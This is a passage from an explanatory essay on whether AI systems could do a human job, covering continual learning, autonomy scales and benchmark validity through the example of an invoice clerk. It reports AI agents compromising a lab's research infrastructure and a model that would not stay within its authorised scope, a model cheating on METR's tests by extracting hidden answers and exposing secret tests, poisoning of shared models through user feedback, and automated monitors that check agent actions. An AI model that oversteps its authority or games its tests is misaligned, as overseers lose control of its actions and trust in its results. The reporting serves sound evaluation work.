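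Greenblatt also doubts that AI needs to learn as efficiently as people to be very capable. Developers can train a model on far more data than a person will ever see, then use what it learned in every copy. He points out that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, while the largest training runs would soon use 10²⁷, or about 3,000 times as many. A system that learned as efficiently as the best humans, and needed no more computation to do so, would therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once. Greenblatt expects AI to automate AI research before it learns that efficiently.

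Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, told Patel that this was their only serious disagreement. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. He expected automated researchers to speed up the search for a method. Patel finds that implausible because he doubts that a system without a child's basic ability to learn could discover how to build one that has it.

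### From the context window to the weights

Four kinds of learning could make use of the manager's explanation of deposits.

The quickest way to learn on the job is in-context learning, in which the model treats the next deposit differently because the explanation is still in its context window. A single correction may be enough, and the model needs no further training.

The clerk could also write a note, or a reusable procedure called a "skill". To learn this way, it has to revise what it has written as well as add to it. Letta's *Evaluating memory in production agents* describes a test in which an agent's memory holds three dated corrections about ordering for an office when a new complaint arrives. According to Letta, which sells memory systems for agents, weaker models tend to just record feedback, while Claude Fable 5 generalised from it. An AI clerk that can do this might replace separate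 notes about pallets, crates and gas bottles with one rule about anything the wholesaler sends back for a refund.

Periodic fine-tuning changes the weights, but not while the clerk is working. At the end of April, the provider could collect the month's invoices with the manager's corrections and train the model on them overnight. In the scenario *AI 2027*, companies do this every week and eventually every day. Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues argue in *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* that developers will still need to update and fine-tune large models after their original training. The difficulty for the wholesaler is choosing the examples. If the clerk booked a deposit wrongly and nobody noticed, training on that month's work would reinforce the mistake.

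Finally, a model could update its weights as it works. NVIDIA describes a method, TTT-E2E, that trains a model on a long text while it reads, storing some of the content in its weights. The researchers tested it on models with 3 billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and measured how well they predicted text and how quickly they ran as the context grew. The results are promising for handling long texts, but they don't show whether a model would be better at a clerk's job in its third month than in its first.

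The post *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning through the weights may arrive sooner than people commonly assume. It says current models have superhuman memory in both their weights and their context windows, but no way to move information from one to the other. The start-up Engram is trying to build one. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram co-founder Jessy Lin says the aim is for models to learn new things and "bake them deeply into the weights", but she expects these methods to be used with tools and well-organised context.

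Few commercial assistants currently change their weights for individual users. Anthropic keeps all business traffic on Fable 5 for 30 days for safety reasons, and says it won't use that data to train new models. If the wholesaler used Fable 5 as its clerk, the manager's corrections could improve the clerk's notes but wouldn't change the model's weights.

### Why change the weights cautiously

Training a model on new material can damage what it already knows, a problem researchers call catastrophic interference. It happens because the same weights contribute to different abilities, such as handling crate deposits and freight invoices. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the current examples, and it doesn't protect other abilities unless the examples include them. An AI clerk that trained for a month on drinks suppliers could get better at crate deposits and worse at freight invoices,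 or at tasks unrelated to invoices.

Developers can reduce the damage by mixing old examples in with the new. They can also freeze the original weights and train a small add-on, often a "low-rank adapter", which they can remove if it causes trouble. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* reports that models forget less if they have had broad training beforehand, and that this benefit grows as the models get larger. Interference may therefore be a smaller obstacle for today's models than older research on small networks suggests.

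In Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026), Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, said that many researchers worry about forgetting, but that he now thinks the more basic problem is that models can't yet learn efficiently from a few examples. A clerk that needed a thousand corrections to learn how pallet deposits work would soon frustrate a manager who expected to explain them once.

Even if the training worked perfectly, the wholesaler might not want its lessons to go into a model that other firms use. Its records include prices and bank details that a competitor would like to see. Its rules may also be wrong for other firms, which could have good reasons to book deposits differently. If users' feedback changes a shared model, someone could also deliberately teach it something harmful. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* raises the possibility of users planting a hidden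 flaw that affects everyone else.

A separate set of weights for each firm would avoid most of this, but it could be expensive. A provider runs a model efficiently by processing thousands of requests on the same weights at once. Patel roughly calculates that DeepSeek V3, a large open model, needs more than 2,400 requests at a time to run efficiently. A large company might have enough traffic to justify its own version, but an individual user could need over a hundred times as much computation per request. Patel notes that this problem arises if a firm's knowledge requires changes to all the weights. Small adapters might avoid it, although they may hold less knowledge.

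Separate weights would also make it harder to change supplier. The wholesaler can copy a notes file to another supplier's model and test it. If the lessons were in the weights, switching would be more like dismissing an experienced clerk and starting again with a new one. The manager can also read the notes and delete a rule that turns out to be wrong. Finding one mistaken lesson among billions of weights is much harder.

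### Separating learning from easier work

A clerk's results can improve because it has learned something or because its work has become easier. An evaluator can find out which by comparing the clerk with a copy whose memory has been wiped, a variation on Chojecki's comparison with a frozen copy. The following figures are invented.

| | Early tasks | Late tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that keeps its memory | 60% | 82% |
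| Copy with its memory wiped before every task | 60% | 70% |

The agent improved by 22 points. The copy improved by 10, even though it could not learn from one task to the next, so the late tasks must have been easier. Experience accounts for the agent's remaining 12 points, the difference between 82 and 70.

The same comparison works when tasks get harder. If the agent had scored 60 per cent throughout while its copy fell from 60 to 45, the agent would have learned a good deal even though its score never rose. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) needs a comparison like this because it orders tasks partly by difficulty. It has five streams of 100 subtasks, and the agent can write or revise skills after each subtask. It measures learning as the difference in performance between running the subtasks in sequence and running them independently.

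An evaluator can't tell from a wiped copy whether the agent generalised from its experience or just looked up old answers, so the late tasks should include some cases, like the crates, that the agent's notes don't cover.

### Continual Learning Bench

In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) applied the memory-wipe comparison to six streams of work. In each, a system can discover something about its surroundings that it couldn't have known from its original training. Experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that experience ought to help.

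| Stream | Length | What a system could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring radio signals | 90 scans | Which transmitters exist, including those that are silent at the moment |
| Fixing software | 19 bugs in two projects | Where the important code is and how to test it |
| Estimating survival from a fictional disease | 20 rounds of data from five studies | Which factors matter across studies that record them differently |
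| Querying a database | 40 questions | What the obscure table and column names mean |
| Playing poker | 120 hands | The fixed habits of each opponent |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 years | How sales of each kind of product grow in each city |

Some of these conditions change during the work. For example, halfway through the database questions, a migration renames a table and moves some prices to a new column. A system that relies on what it learned earlier will then make mistakes, as would a clerk who kept using a supplier's old bank details after the supplier changed banks.

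In the database stream, a system may make up to 15 exploratory queries before each answer. A correct answer earns one point minus the fraction of the 15 queries used, so a correct answer after three queries earns 0.8. A wrong answer earns nothing. A system that has learned the column names can answer with fewer queries and so score higher.

To compare streams, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain from experience by the possible improvement: (average score with memory − average score without) ÷ (maximum score − average score without). In the invented example, the agent gained 12 of the 30 points still available on the late tasks, or 40 per cent. If the stream contained equal numbers of early and late tasks, the average score would be 71 with memory and 65 without, and the overall gain would be 6 ÷ 35, or about 17 per cent. The overall figure is lower because it includes the early tasks, when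 the agent had little experience to use.

The simplest method tested was to keep the whole history in the context window for as long as it fitted. The alternatives were:

- a notepad that the model updates and sees again at each step;
- Mem0, which extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant;
- ACE, which maintains a "playbook" of lessons and updates it after each task;
- the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which summarise long conversations.

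The table shows the results for the two models that the researchers tested most widely.

| Method | Model | Gain from experience | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Whole history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
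| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning outperforms dedicated memory systems. In-context learning clearly beat ACE, which cost about twice as much as the best system and learned a third as much. But with GPT-5.4, Mem0 did as well as keeping the whole history in context, and the gap between Claude Code and the best system is well within the margin of error. The result is therefore better evidence against particular memory systems than against memory systems in general.

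The leading score also depends heavily on one stream, sales forecasting. With the whole history in view, Sonnet 4.6 closed about 71 per cent of the gap in that stream, but only about 3 per cent in poker and an average of about 16 per cent across the five streams other than sales. In the sales stream, agents could keep their program code and trained forecasting models from one year to the next. This bears on Patel's argument because an agent that can store a trained program can leave its successor more than written instructions. It might also build a small image classifier for one laboratory's slides, though it would have to recognise that it needed one.

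Memory sometimes made a system worse. At poker, Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) over 120 hands when it started each hand afresh, but only about 115 with its notepad. In sales forecasting, one agent changed its methods after feedback more sharply than an employer would want. It decided that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York and predicted flat sales for five years. A year later it decided that it had underestimated demand and predicted growth of about 16 per cent a year, although its overall score had barely changed between the two forecasts, from 0.945 to 0.936.

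Other systems relied too heavily on earlier information. Asawa told Snorkel AI that models had trouble updating their information about the database even after an explicit warning about the migration. These errors seem different from ordinary forgetting, because a system can have the right information available and still give it too much or too little weight.

Both sides can find support in these results. The method closest to what Lambert recommends came first, but it captured only about a quarter of the possible improvement, which is roughly Patel's complaint. That figure doesn't show how the systems compare with people, because the maximum score for the database stream requires answering every question correctly with no exploratory queries, which no new employee could do. Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, is still collecting human results for some of the streams.

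### Newer models and the missing comparison

The models in these tests date from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones appear to learn more from their notes. In Anthropic's tests with the card game Slay the Spire, access to a lasting set of files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved the older Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 also reached the final act three times as often. According to Asawa, Anthropic also used Continual Learning Bench and found that Fable 5 did better than Opus or Sonnet when it managed its own memory.

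A company ran these tests on its own product, and one of them is a game. Still, they suggest that better models can get more out of notes even if their weights never change as they work. This counts against the strongest version of the saxophone argument, in which a better reader wouldn't help much because the notes can't contain the skill.

Asawa nevertheless expects learning through the weights to go further eventually. He thinks the weaknesses of note-keeping systems will mostly disappear during 2026, but that learning through context will not scale as well or be as stable. Changing the weights also changes how a model explores and what it predicts will happen next, so one lesson can affect how it learns the following one. He admits that research on these methods is at a much earlier stage and that researchers don't yet know all the ways they can fail.

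Nobody has tested this prediction on Continual Learning Bench. Asawa and colleagues evaluated no system that changes its weights, although they hope other researchers will submit some. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still lists the original 12 systems, while other leaderboards on the same page include much newer models. A useful test would compare a system that updates its weights with one that keeps good notes, giving both of them, and a reset copy of each, the same stream of work. It would also run for much longer than 120 hands of poker.

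## How much independence is required, and how it is measured

The proposals for an employee standard all expect some independence, because an AI clerk could remember every correction, improve each month and still take up its manager's whole day by asking what to do next after each invoice. The wholesaler would have a very good assistant but would still need a clerk. However, people use "autonomy" for several different things, and a system can have one without the others.

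### Four things called autonomy

The simplest sense of autonomy is working for a long time without help. According to *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay on how much people should be involved in an agent's work, roboticists broadly use the word this way. A script that matches invoice numbers all night is autonomous in this sense, although it never decides anything. Chojecki's autonomy score counts uninterrupted actions, so it measures little besides this kind of autonomy.

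People also call a system autonomous if it chooses its own steps. The manager might ask why a packaging firm's totals are always wrong and leave the clerk to decide whether to read the delivery notes or phone the warehouse. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) found that much of the literature uses "agentic" roughly this way. They contrast generative AI, which waits for a prompt, with agentic AI, which they call proactive. In their example, a generative system suggests a travel itinerary, while an agentic one also makes the bookings and checks that they don't clash with the traveller's other plans. But the traveller still had to ask for a trip. Singapore's framework for governing agentic AI, which they quote, similarly describes agents as working towards "a user-defined goal".

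Starting work unasked also requires noticing what needs attention. Nobody had told the clerk to look for fraud when she phoned a supplier in May about its changed bank details, so she had to see for herself that the change mattered.

Finally, a system might set its own goals. The clerk set many small ones, such as clearing all the disputed invoices before the end of the month, but the wholesaler decided that she should pay suppliers correctly and on time. Few employees choose the ultimate goals of their work. A research director has far more freedom than a clerk, but the company can still close the laboratory. If the clerk decided that small suppliers deserved their money first and quietly paid them early, she would be more autonomous in this sense, but she might well lose her job.

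An employee therefore needs to work without constant help, choose sensible steps and start some work unasked. How much of each depends on the job. A call-centre operator may rarely need to start work unasked, while a sales manager who waited for instructions couldn't do the job. If a definition of autonomous AGI also required a system to choose its ultimate goals, most of the workforce wouldn't meet it. Chen and colleagues think autonomy isn't part of intelligence, but by autonomy they mainly mean starting work and forming goals. Someone could agree with them and still expect an intelligent system to choose its own steps.

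### Two scales and one clerk

Morris and colleagues describe six levels of autonomy, based on how a person and an AI system share a task:

- Level 0: the person does everything without AI.
- Level 1, "tool": the person controls the task and uses AI for routine parts of it.
- Level 2, "consultant": the AI does substantial work, but only when someone calls on it.
- Level 3, "collaborator": the person and the AI work as equals and agree on goals and tasks as they go.
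- Level 4, "expert": the AI drives the work, and the person gives guidance or does some subtasks.
- Level 5, "agent": the AI is fully autonomous.

A system that checks an invoice whenever someone uploads one is at level 2. An AI system that worked as the human clerk did in April, handling the invoices itself while the manager gave feedback, would be at level 4. By the end of May it would be close to level 5, because a fully autonomous system on this scale can still ask people questions. Morris and colleagues expect a level 5 system to act as people intend without continuous oversight and to know when to consult them.

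Morris and colleagues also predict how capable a system must be before each level is likely to work. They think level 5 probably requires an "exceptional" AGI, one that matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults. Invoice clerks work mostly unsupervised, though few are nearly that skilled. Some extra caution about machines seems reasonable, since a manager can usually guess how a person would behave in an unforeseen situation. Morris and colleagues also allow that a system with an unusual strength might earn more autonomy for particular tasks. Still, under their prediction, an AI clerk would have to be much more capable than employers require a human clerk to be.

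*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the role each leaves to the user. The last column applies them to the wholesaler.

| Level | The user's role | What the manager would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Check the invoices herself and ask the system for help when she wants it |
| 2 | Collaborator | Divide the invoices with the system and take over its share whenever she likes |
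| 3 | Consultant | Comment on its plans and answer its questions, but leave the work to it |
| 4 | Approver | Sign off large payments, supply passwords and help when it is stuck |
| 5 | Observer | Read the activity log, with an emergency off-switch as her only control |

The two scales are easy to confuse because "consultant" refers to the AI on the first and the human on the second, and the same number can mean quite different things on each.

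On the user's scale, an AI system in the clerk's position would start at about level 3 in March and reach level 4 by May. It should never reach level 5, where the user can't give the agent any new instructions, because employees still take instructions from a boss. The wholesaler could tell even its most trusted clerk to stop paying a particular supplier, and would expect her to do so. Someone who says a system must be "fully autonomous" to count as an employee therefore needs to specify the scale. Full autonomy on Morris and colleagues' scale describes an experienced employee fairly well, but on the user's scale it rules out employment.

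Initiative counts for little on either scale. In the essay, an agent's work begins with a request from a user, even at level 5. An AI clerk that processed every invoice alone but never mentioned the changed bank details could reach the same level as one that reported them.

### Why ability doesn't settle it

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* mainly argues that developers can choose how autonomous an agent is, whatever its abilities. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it has to consult its user before every action, while a weak agent can have a lot if its task is simple and well defined. Morris and colleagues similarly say that greater ability "unlocks" new ways of working with AI but doesn't determine which one people choose.

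Employers make the same choice about people. The wholesaler might require a second signature on any payment above £5,000, however long the clerk has worked there, and this wouldn't be evidence that she couldn't read an invoice.

The employer also decides what tools to provide. The essay uses "agency" for the capacity to act intentionally, which is limited by the agent's tools, and "autonomy" for how far the agent works without its user. An agent that runs calculations all day with no supervision has high autonomy but low agency. An AI clerk without a phone line couldn't call the supplier to check the new bank details, even if they looked suspicious.

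Some evidence suggests that users give AI systems less independence than the systems could handle. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* tracks how long Claude Code works before it stops. Among the longest-running sessions, this time rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were only part of the reason. Users may also have been learning to trust the agent or giving it bigger jobs. Anthropic concluded that its models could work more autonomously than they did in practice. Anthropic (2026) also distinguishes the autonomy a model is given from the autonomy it is capable of in its Economic Index, which measures "the degree of autonomy afforded to Claude".

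This makes independence hard to judge from outside. An AI clerk may ask about every invoice because it can't decide for itself or because its manager told it to. If it never asks, it may be very good at the job, or the manager may have stopped checking its work.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes an "assisted evaluation" to find out how much help a system needs. The evaluator picks a pass mark and runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it fails, the evaluator runs it again with a person, or another AI system, available to approve or reject its actions. If it fails again, the helper also gives advice, and the evaluator continues down the levels, adding more help at each one, until the agent passes. The wholesaler could set its pass mark at 490 correct out of 500 old invoices. A system that got 470 right alone and 493 with a manager approving its decisions would be at level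 4.

This result would be useful to the wholesaler, but it depends on the system's ability as well as its design. If the developer improved only the model, the same clerk might pass while working alone and move up to level 5, even though it still asked for approval in the office. The test measures the least supervision under which a system does acceptable work. The employer then has to decide how much more supervision it wants, based on the harm a mistake could do. A payment to a fraudster, for example, may be harder to reverse than a wrong entry.

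### What the developers measured in 2026

AI companies have started to publish figures on how independently their systems work in the companies' own research departments. These figures are mostly self-reported, and they cover a job the companies know unusually well.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work as of August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

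The definition of "leads" comes from *Toward an O∗NET for AI R&D* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI, which divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI automates each one, from 0 for no use to 5 for autonomous work. At level 3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and combines the parts. At level 4, "leads", AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Anthropic put more than 90 per cent of its research work at level 3 or 4, and none at level 5.

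"Leads" is therefore a rather strong word for what the index measures. Someone who leads a team normally has a say in what the team does, but here a person makes the request and approves the output. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) keeps the word in quotation marks. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) uses "drives" instead, which makes it easier to forget the supervisor.

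An increase from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is still striking, and Anthropic's rating method probably doesn't explain all of it. But the exact figure is uncertain, because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its systems and data, and they could check later figures.

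Claude's share of all the work can also rise without researchers handing over their old work, if Claude leads many new tasks. In an earlier Anthropic staff survey, employees reported that 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have happened without it, such as building extra data dashboards. Most said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20 per cent of their work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that, by the company's own measurements, OpenAI has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system chooses the steps, but people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set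 its own research questions and need less supervision.

OpenAI also reported that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person 4 to 8 hours had involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome.

A task of this size would be roughly a day's work at the wholesaler. If the manager had to step in at least once on most days, she would find that normal for a new clerk in March but disappointing in May. The figure doesn't show which of these is closer to OpenAI's experience. It also doesn't distinguish between times when a researcher corrected the agent's mistake, supplied a missing detail or changed her mind, and only the mistake is clearly the agent's fault.

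Other numbers in the report measure how much the agents work rather than how independently they work. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. Until June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. Four agents running at once count as the same amount of work whether a researcher corrects all of them or leaves them alone. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output.

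Anthropic came closest to applying the employee test directly in its risk report of February 2026. It argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers, and that the risk from automated research was therefore very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them, and it had found in earlier research that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. An employer who asks staff whether an AI could do a whole job may have the same problem, especially if the AI hasn't been tried in that job.

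METR also objected that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could replace a researcher. A later METR investigation, based on unusually deep access to Anthropic, seems to support this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports METR's estimate that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's part in the research, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. This is better evidence than a survey of 16 people, but it concerns speed rather than independence, and a company could double its pace even if its agents never finished a task without a person's help.

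### Staying within authority

More independence doesn't always make a better employee. When the clerk phoned the supplier about its bank details, she used her initiative within her job. If she had instead guessed the password to the supplier's email account and searched it, she would have shown more initiative and perhaps reached the right answer sooner, but the wholesaler would have had to dismiss her.

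OpenAI faced a problem of this kind in September 2026, when it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, attributed the decision to safety concerns, including that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A system that finds a way around every obstacle looks better on a task benchmark than one that stops and asks, but it is less useful to an employer if it also goes around the limits on its authority, because someone has to watch it.

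OpenAI had already restricted its agents for a similar reason. In July it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The agents had the same abilities afterwards but less freedom, because of how they had behaved.

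Even a highly intelligent system could understand its limits and still overstep them. Overstepping may be a kind of incompetence when the system misunderstands an instruction, but a clerk can know she isn't allowed to approve a payment and approve it anyway because the manager is away. Testing whether a system can state the rules won't reveal this. The evaluator has to give it a task that would be easier if it broke the rules, and see what it does.

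A system can also ask for approval too often. Suppose six of 60 invoices need the manager's decision. A system that refers all 60 to her never exceeds its authority but saves her no time, while one that refers none saves her a lot of time but exceeds its authority six times. A test of independence should therefore count both unauthorised actions and unnecessary questions, and weight them by the harm they do, since a single payment to a fraudster could do more harm than months of unnecessary questions.

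*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests that an outside body could issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and working environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if any of these changed. A certificate would work somewhat like a clerk's signing limit, but it would specify how closely a person must be involved rather than which actions are forbidden. The essay also points out two weaknesses of supervision by approval. An agent may not recognise which actions are important enough to need approval, and a bored approver may agree to everything.

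At a large scale, people can approve few of the agents' actions anyway. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August, and that an automatic monitor checked every action before it went ahead. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, which came to over 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions that month. Some of these blocks were presumably false alarms, and the monitor may have missed other actions that it should have stopped. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of these reached a human. Machines do most of the supervision that lets agents work without people, so an employer who relies on it needs to know how well the monitor performs, as well as how well the clerk does.

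### Judging the person and the system together

Some AI researchers think independence is the wrong target. Developers tend to build what benchmarks reward, and most benchmarks compare an AI system working alone with a person working alone. The researchers worry that this encourages systems that replace people, which would hurt wages and people's control over their lives, when the same effort could produce systems that make people better at their jobs. They would rather measure how well a person and an AI system work together.

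They also argue that solo tests miss abilities that matter in most workplaces, such as asking a good question or explaining a decision so that a colleague can check it. The system that scores best alone may not be the best partner. Suppose the human clerk makes 12 mistakes in 1,000 invoices and an AI system makes ten. Those scores don't show how well the two would work together. If they make different mistakes and check each other's work, only two or three might remain. But if the clerk can't tell when the system is likely to be wrong, she may accept its errors and add some of her own.

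Tests of teams are slower and more expensive, because they need people. The results also depend on who takes part, since some people are much better than others at working with AI. Simulated users could make early tests cheaper, but they don't get tired or bored as real ones do.

Supporters of the employee standard can accept most of this argument, because employees also have to work with other people. An AI clerk that nobody could question or correct would be a poor colleague no matter how few mistakes it made. Both kinds of test can also be used together. The wholesaler could divide similar invoices among a person working alone, an AI system working alone, a person and an AI system working side by side, and a pair in which the system prepares the entries overnight and the person reviews them in the morning. It could then count the errors and hours for each arrangement, and check later whether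 the person had become better or worse at the job without help.

If the clerk and the system together did best, the wholesaler would have a good reason to keep the clerk and give her the system. It would still need the result for the system working alone to know whether the AI could hold the job by itself.

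## Whether benchmark scores predict performance at work

The wholesaler could find out whether an AI system can do the clerk's job by giving it the job for three months. Most managers would want some evidence before they handed over the accounts, and benchmark scores are the easiest to get. Several groups have compared automatic scores with the judgments of people who know the work, and the scores were usually too high, sometimes by a factor of two or more.

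### Narrow tests for general workers

Developers want agents that can do any job, but they score them on narrow tasks. Hawkins (2025), in *Improving AGI Evaluation*, calls this "a central tension in the evaluation of AGI". In his view, researchers have mostly based tasks on their own intuitions about intelligence, and these tasks have a poor record. He would rather borrow methods from data scientists, who have to show that a model will work reliably in a bank or an insurance company.

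In one of his proposals, an evaluator builds a simulated workplace, much like the wholesaler's office, where the system processes documents from an inbox according to a job manual. In a few cases the manual's rules conflict, and the system has to ask for more information or refer the case to its manager. In the easiest version, the instructions name the two rules that may conflict and explain what to do, so a system that passed only this version would need a manager who already knew which rules might conflict. In the hardest version, the system gets only the inbox and the manual.

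Hawkins also wants to rule out memorised answers. In his example, an evaluator trains a model only on material that predates the paper introducing Bitcoin, gives it that paper's references and sees whether it can produce equivalent work. This would be a convincing test, but few evaluators could afford to train a large model for it.

Cost is also the main reason to keep fixed tasks. A developer can rerun them on every new model without anyone reading the results, and can compare this year's score with last year's. A benchmark that greatly exaggerates how well systems would do a job can still be useful if the system with the higher score would usually do the job better.

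### Hours of human work

METR's time horizon expresses benchmark results as a length of working time. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of a set of software tasks, then runs a model on them. The model generally succeeds less often as the tasks get longer. Its 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it would succeed half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon might finish a one-hour task in minutes. The horizon is measured only on software tasks, so the same model might fail at an hour of some other kind of work. An employer would also need a success rate well above 50 per cent for routine work such as invoicing.

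In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results, depending on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it added code to its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests.

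| How METR treats the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| It discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The highest is far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The usual rule gives a usable number, but nobody knows how many of those tasks Sol could have solved without cheating. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It used other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, to judge that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models.

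An employer would probably prefer the usual rule and might want a harsher one, because a clerk who copied the auditor's total to make the accounts balance would have done something worse than failing to balance them.

### Work that a client would accept

Two benchmarks test systems on professional work outside software. OpenAI's GDPval covers tasks from a range of occupations and has experts from those industries grade the results. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with Scale Labs, uses real jobs that clients commissioned. According to The Decoder, it has 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers, worth a combined $144,000. The projects include architecture, animation, audio, product design and data analysis.

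Each project comes with the client's brief, the input files and the work a paid professional delivered. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's. The "automation rate" is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* reports that when the index came out, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.1 and GPT-5 scored 1.7. Less than eight months later, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 for Claude Fable 5 (16.1 according to The Decoder). All of these models are older than GPT-6 Astra.

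Part of the increase may come from changes in the test setup rather than from better models. The Center ran the newer models in their developers' own coding harnesses, gave them extra tools for operating a computer, and allowed up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that criticised the work, as a demanding client would, until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

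Work on these projects can look finished when it isn't. One client wanted her engagement ring redesigned with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude. For another client, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture was supposed to show a 3D model, but the model was malformed and had no textures. A judge who didn't open the 3D file could easily have accepted the work.

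The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge to see whether it could replace the human judges. It adjusted the AI judge until it passed about 3 per cent of four earlier models' projects overall, close to the 3.3 per cent that the human judges passed. The AI judge then passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, while the human judges passed 6.25 and 8.33 per cent. But it ranked the models in almost the same order as the human judges did. The wholesaler could therefore have used it to choose between two systems, but not to decide whether either was good enough to hire.

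OpenAI found a milder version of this problem with GDPval. Its automated grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index can give very different impressions of the same model, partly because they differ in their choice of judge and tasks. Many of the index's projects require specialised programs for 3D design, video or sound, which current agents operate badly, while GDPval includes more documents and other office work. The pass mark also matters, because a report that a grader likes may still need an hour's work before a client would pay for it. Neither score measures the percentage of all jobs, or even of all tasks, that AI can do.

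The index also casts doubt on using time horizons for jobs in general. The Center compared results with the time each professional took and found that models didn't fail more often on longer projects. The models couldn't do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. A model with an 11-hour horizon in software could therefore fail at a ten-minute task in an accounts office.

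### Passing the tests and passing review

The most direct way to find out how much an automatic score misses is to have people review the same work. METR has done this twice with changes to open-source software. The maintainers of an open-source project review each proposed change and decide whether to "merge" it, or make it part of the project.

In the first study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects. Each task had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. About 38 per cent of the agent's attempts passed the tests the maintainers had written, with a margin of error of 19 points either way. METR's staff then reviewed 15 attempts and found none that could be merged without changes.

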